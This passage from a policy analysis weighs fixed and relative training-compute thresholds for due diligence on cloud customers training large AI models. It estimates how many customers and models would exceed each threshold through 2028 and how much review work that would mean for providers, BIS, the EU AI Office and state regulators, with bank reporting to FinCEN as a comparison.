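The limited data from early 2025 are consistent with this. From January to May, developers released four models that Epoch AI puts above 4.6 × 10^25: Grok-3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Five other models from those months, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, have no estimate but could also be above it. The total is therefore four to nine models in five months, or about 10 to 22 a year.

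Epoch AI uses another relative definition, labeling a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. This definition doesn't require a forecast of compute, but the number of new frontier models can vary from year to year, and can exceed ten if many developers overtake one another in quick succession.

The main argument for a relative threshold is that it keeps the number of reviews manageable while concentrating them on the largest models, which are also the most likely to have new abilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly says that thresholds above the frontier apply where new, hard-to-predict capabilities are expected. It warns that a threshold below the frontier, though the most cautious choice, may create unnecessary regulatory burdens.

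The same work also shows how quickly a fixed compute threshold can become outdated. In March 2025 it described 10^26 as above the frontier and 10^25 as at the frontier, but Grok-3 had passed 10^26 the month before.

The argument against a relative threshold is that a model does not become safer when someone else trains a bigger one. *Training Compute Thresholds* defends compute as a basis for regulation because it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks. If a certain amount of compute is enough to produce a dangerous capability, a rising threshold will eventually exempt models with that capability.

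This objection is serious. If the compute used in the largest run grows by a factor of 4.1 each year from Grok-3's level, a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run would reach 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP by 2028. A developer could then train a model with six times as much compute as Grok-4, the largest known run as of September 2026, and stay below the threshold. At $2 per H100-hour, a customer could spend more than $4 billion on a single run without triggering enhanced due diligence.

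Better training methods strengthen the objection. Epoch AI cites estimates that these methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. After three years, a developer could therefore match the capability of a 10^26 FLOP run with 7 × 10^23 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. By this argument, a threshold based on risk should fall over time, whereas a relative threshold rises.

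Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, weakens both kinds of threshold. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Rules usually count only the compute used to train the small model, so a customer could rent very little compute and still get a capable model.

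A relative threshold also has practical problems. Setting it requires knowing the size of the largest run, which developers increasingly keep secret. A single run can also move the threshold for everyone. Before February 2025, the largest known run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, which would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok-3 would have raised it ninefold. All 25 models with an estimate on Epoch AI's list are above the earlier threshold, but only six are above the later one. Some of a cloud provider's customers would have dropped out of enhanced due diligence even though their own use had not changed.

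A compromise is to raise the threshold more slowly than the largest run grows. If the threshold doubled every year while the largest run grew 4.1 times, the number of new models above it would rise by four to five a year, about half the increase under a fixed threshold. The choice depends on what the checks are for. A regulator worried about a known danger, such as help with biological weapons, has little reason to let the threshold rise. A regulator that wants early warning of new capabilities can accept a relative threshold more easily, provided it has a reliable figure for the largest run.

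### Forecasting firms and cloud customers

Neither forecast covers how many firms will train these models or how many customers will rent the chips. Epoch AI lists the number of developers as a subject for future work.

The forecasts of model counts cannot be reliably converted into numbers of developers, because the average number of models per developer could change. At the current average of 2.75, Kumar and Manning's forecast of 165 models above 10^25 at the end of 2028 would imply 60 developers. If the 12 firms already on the list trained all 165, the average would rise to nearly 14 and there would still be 12 developers. The forecasts provide no basis for choosing between 12 and 60. They also leave out customers that use large amounts of compute for experiments, for serving models or for models they never announce.

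A rough alternative is to forecast from the growth of chip supply. Suppose each customer's use grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, in line with the world's AI computing capacity, and use follows a Pareto distribution with exponent a. The number of customers above a fixed threshold then grows by a factor of 2.6^a each year, which is 1.6 if a is 0.5 and 2.6 if a is 1. The 8 to 12 firms with evidence of renting more than 10^25 FLOP a year in late 2026 would become 21 to 31 by late 2028 if a is 0.5, and 54 to 81 if a is 1.

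These figures have the same gaps as the starting count, which includes only firms whose rentals are public. They are also based on the assumption that small and large customers grow at the same rate. If the leading developers take most of the new chips, the number of customers above the threshold will grow more slowly, even as the total computing they rent rises.

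## The review work that the counts imply

Enhanced due diligence takes time from the provider's staff, who examine the customer, and from the officials who read what the provider sends. The main practical argument for a high threshold is that few customers would exceed it, so neither group would have much work to do.

### The argument for a high threshold

A small office can enforce the rule if a few customers use most of the computing that providers rent out, if the threshold is well above what nearly everyone else uses and stays well above it as the market grows, and if each review takes a limited amount of time.

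BIS made a similar argument for its September 2024 reporting proposal. It wrote in the Federal Register that small firms rarely have the computing power needed to exceed its thresholds. It expected more companies to exceed them as AI developed, but added that updating the thresholds "may limit the number of additional impacted entities".

Company filings support the premise that use is concentrated, at least at the specialised providers. Whether nearly all customers fall below a threshold depends on its level. At 10^25 FLOP a year, the highest estimate from chip supply is about 1,170 customers worldwide, compared with the 1.84 million new accounts a year in BIS's high case for its cloud proposal. At 10^23, that estimate rises to 118,000, which is a lot to examine closely. A fixed threshold also covers more customers every year, so the third premise holds only if a regulator keeps raising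 the level.

The assumption about review time is the weakest, because a review can be anything from an identity check to months of questions. BIS's own estimates for different tasks vary by a factor of 1,000.

### Hours per review

The yearly workload is

hours = customers above the threshold × reviews per customer × hours per review + hours on false alarms + hours on customers near the threshold.

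A false alarm is an account that the provider flags but that the rule was not meant to cover. The formula needs separate figures for providers and regulators because the provider carries out the review of each customer, while the regulator reads the provider's notifications and follows up on the few that look suspicious.

The table uses BIS's time estimates from 2024 and assumes that one person works 1,800 hours a year.

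| Task | Who does it | Hours | Tasks per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Provider | 20 minutes | 5,400 |
| Review of one notification | Two officials, 4 hours each | 8 | 225 |
| Review of one notification | Two officials, 10 hours each | 20 | 90 |
| A year of reports and answers on large models | AI developer | 333 | 5 |

The two rows for notifications cover both readings of BIS's inconsistent cost estimate.

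The 333 hours are the time a developer would spend reporting on itself, so they are only a proxy for the time a provider would need to examine that developer. The figure also assumes that 15 companies split BIS's total of 5,000 hours. If only six companies did, each would spend 833 hours.

At these rates, a million identity checks take about 333,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 185 people. Three hundred deep reviews take about 100,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 56 people. Replacing the million checks with 300 deep reviews would cut the number of customers reviewed by 99.97 percent but the work by only 70 percent.

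The survey of banks that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited implies that each customer review takes 4 to 38 hours. At 4 hours each, 300 reviews would take 1,200 hours. At 38 hours each, they would take 11,400 hours, or about a year's work for six people. The work required under a high threshold therefore depends at least as much on what providers have to ask as on how many customers they have to ask.

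### Hours at each threshold

The next table assumes that each customer requires one 333-hour deep review and one 20-hour notification a year. The low counts at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP come from published contracts. There is evidence that eight firms rent more than 10^25 FLOP a year, and five of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Reflection) have contracts large enough to exceed 10^26. The low count at 10^23 is extrapolated from the count of eight firms, using a tail exponent of 0.5. The high counts are the largest estimates based on chip supply at the end of 2025.

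| Threshold, FLOP a year | Customers | Provider hours | Provider staff | Regulator hours | Regulator staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 80 to 118,000 | 27,000 to 39 million | 15 to 22,000 | 1,600 to 2.4 million | 1 to 1,300 |
| 10^25 | 8 to 1,170 | 2,700 to 390,000 | 1.5 to 216 | 160 to 23,400 | 0.1 to 13 |
| 10^26 | 5 to 240 | 1,700 to 80,000 | 1 to 44 | 100 to 4,800 | 0.1 to 3 |

At 10^25, even the high count would require only 13 officials. Providers would need about 216 people in total, which companies whose largest customers spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year can afford. The argument for a high threshold therefore holds at 10^25 and 10^26 if each customer needs one notification a year. At 10^23, it holds only if the true count is near the bottom of the range.

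Uncertainty about the count affects the estimated review work more than the choice between the two higher thresholds does. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 cuts the high estimate by a factor of five, while the high and low estimates at 10^25 differ by a factor of almost 150.

One notification a year may be too few. The reporting proposal called for quarterly notices, which would raise the high case at 10^25 from 13 officials to 52. Large customers also tend to use several providers, each of which would have to send its own notification. The eight firms in the low count form at least 18 firm-provider pairs, or an average of 2.25 providers per firm. If that average held for all 1,170 customers, quarterly notices would require 117 officials. Most smaller customers probably use fewer providers, so 117 is too high, but quarterly reporting and duplicate notifications could still multiply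 the work several times.

When a new rule takes effect, every existing customer above the threshold also needs a review at once. According to Jones Day, the export rule of November 2026, for example, gives companies that already provide restricted firms with more computing than it allows 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. If a due diligence rule with a threshold of 10^25 set the same deadline, officials would have to read the high case's 1,170 notifications in a quarter of a year. That would take 52 people, even if 13 could handle the notifications that came afterwards.

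### False alarms and customers near the threshold

A provider cannot ignore customers just below the threshold, because some will cross it during the year. For every 100 customers above the threshold, the Pareto formula gives 41 more who use between half the threshold and the threshold if the exponent is 0.5, and 100 more if it is 1. Some customers may also split their use among accounts or providers to stay below the threshold.

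False alarms add little to a provider's review work when full reviews are long, but a lot when they are short. Suppose a provider flags 100 accounts by their chip-hours and finds that 30 are false alarms because they run simulations or serve finished models. It spends 20 hours clearing each of the 30, and ten hours a year monitoring each customer near the threshold. These tasks take 1,000 to 1,600 hours. Full reviews of the other 70 accounts, at 333 hours each, take about 23,300 hours, so the extra work adds only 4 to 7 percent. If a full review took 38 hours, the same extra work would add 38 to 60 percent.

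Penalties can increase the number of false alarms that reach the regulator. Under the cloud proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have penalised a provider for not reporting a covered training run that it "should know" about. An unsure provider would have had good reason to report, since doing so would have reduced its risk of a penalty and BIS expected a report to take only 20 minutes. Two officials would then have spent 8 to 20 hours on the report.

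### The workload in 2028

The counts assume, as before, that customers' compute use grows by a factor of 2.6 a year. With an exponent of 0.5, the low counts rise by a factor of 2.6 between late 2026 and late 2028. The high counts start a year earlier and use an exponent of 1, so they rise by a factor of almost 18 by late 2028. At the 10^26 threshold, the high count for 2028 starts from 107 customers, the larger of the estimates made with that exponent.

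| Threshold, FLOP a year | Customers, late 2028 | Provider staff | Regulator staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 210 to 2.1 million | 39 to 380,000 | 2 to 23,000 |
| 10^25 | 21 to 20,600 | 4 to 3,800 | 0.2 to 230 |
| 10^26 | 13 to 1,900 | 2 to 350 | 0.1 to 21 |

The high figures combine several generous assumptions, so they are better treated as upper limits than as forecasts. Even so, a 10^25 threshold that needed at most 13 officials at the start could need more than 200 three years later. At 10^26, the high figure for 2028 is only 21 officials.

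A rule could also require reviews of models instead of customers, and officials could then estimate the workload more directly from Kumar and Manning's forecast. Their median forecast is that the total number of models above 10^25 FLOP will rise from 117 at the end of 2027 to 165 at the end of 2028. If officials spent 333 hours on each of the 48 new models in 2028, they would need 16,000 hours, or nine people. Reviewing all 165 models every year would take 55,000 hours, or 31 people. At the top of the forecast's range, 306 models, annual reviews would take 57 people. Reviewing each model only once would save most of this work, but officials would miss later changes, such as further training.

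### Staff at the agencies

BIS is the agency most likely to enforce a US rule for cloud customers. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that funded positions at BIS grew from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024. BIS asked for 830 positions and $303 million for fiscal 2026 in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Congress approved $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. At the requested cost per position, that would pay for about 640 positions. BIS has since asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027.

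Only some of these people do work that resembles a customer review. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* puts the staff of BIS's Export Administration division at 218 and its workload at more than 30,000 licence applications a year. That is about 138 applications per employee, or at most 13 hours per application. A 20-hour notification would take about one and a half times as long as the average licence application.

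| Workload, at 20 hours per notification | Officials needed | Share of the 218 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26, high count | 3 | 1% |
| 10^25, high count | 13 | 6% |
| 10^25, high count, quarterly notices | 52 | 24% |
| 10^25, high count for 2028 | 230 | 105% |
| 10^23, high count | 1,300 | 600% |

The division has little time for new work. The November 2026 rule introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This will probably add to the 30,000 applications. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, also told Congress in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*.

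Visits to customers would be harder to fit in than paperwork. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. In these checks, officials verify who is using exported goods and for what. Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88 percent of them. Visiting each of 1,170 large cloud customers once a year would increase the total by 64 percent.

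Most of the positions BIS wants for 2027 are for investigators. The request includes 290 more export enforcement agents but only 38 specialised engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The engineers would advise on licences and testify in criminal cases. They would also be best able to judge whether a customer's account of its training is plausible, so review work that needs 13 full-time staff could occupy a third of them.

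The AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's duties for models above 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but many of them work on research funding and industrial policy. A deep review of each of the 77 models that Kumar and Manning expect by the end of 2026 would take about 14 people, and the 165 expected by the end of 2028 would take 31. The office should need fewer reviewers than this because, as Kumar and Manning point out, the Act does not apply to models available only outside the EU, such as in China.

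California's attorney general enforces the state's frontier AI law, and New York's law gives the job to an office in its Department of Financial Services. Both laws regulate developers, so neither office has to review cloud customers. If a state did add such reviews, a team of five could read 450 notifications a year at 20 hours each, enough to cover the high count at 10^26 but not at 10^25.

### The experience with bank reports

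US banks already examine their customers and report some of them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. In fiscal 2023, FinCEN received about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions. It had roughly 300 employees. If all of them had spent the whole year reading suspicious activity reports, they could have given each one about seven minutes.

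FinCEN keeps the reports it receives in a database without trying to read them all, and investigators search it when they already have a suspect or a lead. This can work well for solving crimes. It would suit AI less well if due diligence were meant to stop a dangerous training run, because someone would have to read the notification before the run ended.

Inflation has also lowered the fixed threshold for cash reports in real terms. Banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s. That sum in 1972 was worth about $73,000 in 2023 dollars, so the rule now covers much smaller transactions than it once did. This sevenfold drop took five decades. If the compute used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.1 each year, a fixed compute threshold falls that far relative to the largest run in about 17 months.

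The numbers for cloud customers are far smaller than those for bank transactions. With the high count of 118,000 customers at 10^23, BIS's 218 licensing staff could spend a little over three hours on each notification if they did nothing else. That is far more than FinCEN's seven minutes but less than half the eight hours in BIS's lower estimate. At 10^25 or above, officials could read every notification properly for at least the first few years.

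### What to do when the counts outgrow the staff

Kumar and Manning expect the growing number of models to strain governments' ability to enforce their rules. They suggest that governments could hire more staff while lightening the duties for less risky models, or exclude some models from the rules.

Budgets have grown far more slowly than the counts, which limits the simplest answer, hiring more staff. BIS's funded positions increased by about 3.4 percent a year from 2013 to 2024, while Kumar and Manning's median total above 10^25 grows by about 46 percent a year from 2026 to 2028. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and worked out its staffing needs one budget at a time, so it will probably notice the extra work only after it arrives.

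Lighter duties would save time immediately. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, suggests in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that BIS could sort reports by urgency and tag groups of them for particular agencies. But officials cannot tell which customers are low-risk until they have looked at them. Light reviews can also become a formality. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, complained that licences "were being rubber-stamped" before the current administration, even for sensitive technologies. He was criticising his political opponents, but 13 hours per application is little time for a thorough investigation.

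Others want reviews to be more thorough. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He asked BIS to collect the raw data from safety tests, arguing that averages can hide rare but dangerous results. He also asked for profiles of the testers and notice of unexpected model behaviour within a week, and wanted cloud providers to check domestic customers who use substantial computing, including how they intend to use it. Each proposal has a good reason behind it, but together they would increase both the number of customers to review and the hours spent on each. If raw data raised the reading time from 20 to 40 hours, the high case at 10^25 would need 26 officials instead of 13.

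Raising the threshold cuts the count most reliably. Kumar and Manning expect 27 models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2028, close to the 24 they expect above 10^26 by the end of 2026. A regulator could keep the total roughly constant by raising the threshold tenfold over those two years. The objection is that the models no longer covered are as dangerous as before. The regulator also needs the legal power to change the threshold. Kumar and Manning noted that both the EU AI Office and BIS had this power, but BIS's was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS formally withdrew in November 2026.

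BIS has recently left most of the work to companies. Its November rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, while officials deal mainly with the licence applications that follow. This keeps the government's hours low, but it relies on companies to find problems with customers they earn money from. Companies may also have to interpret the rule with little help, since *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry. A provider that cannot get an answer from BIS has to either spend longer on its own review or file a cautious report that officials then have to read.
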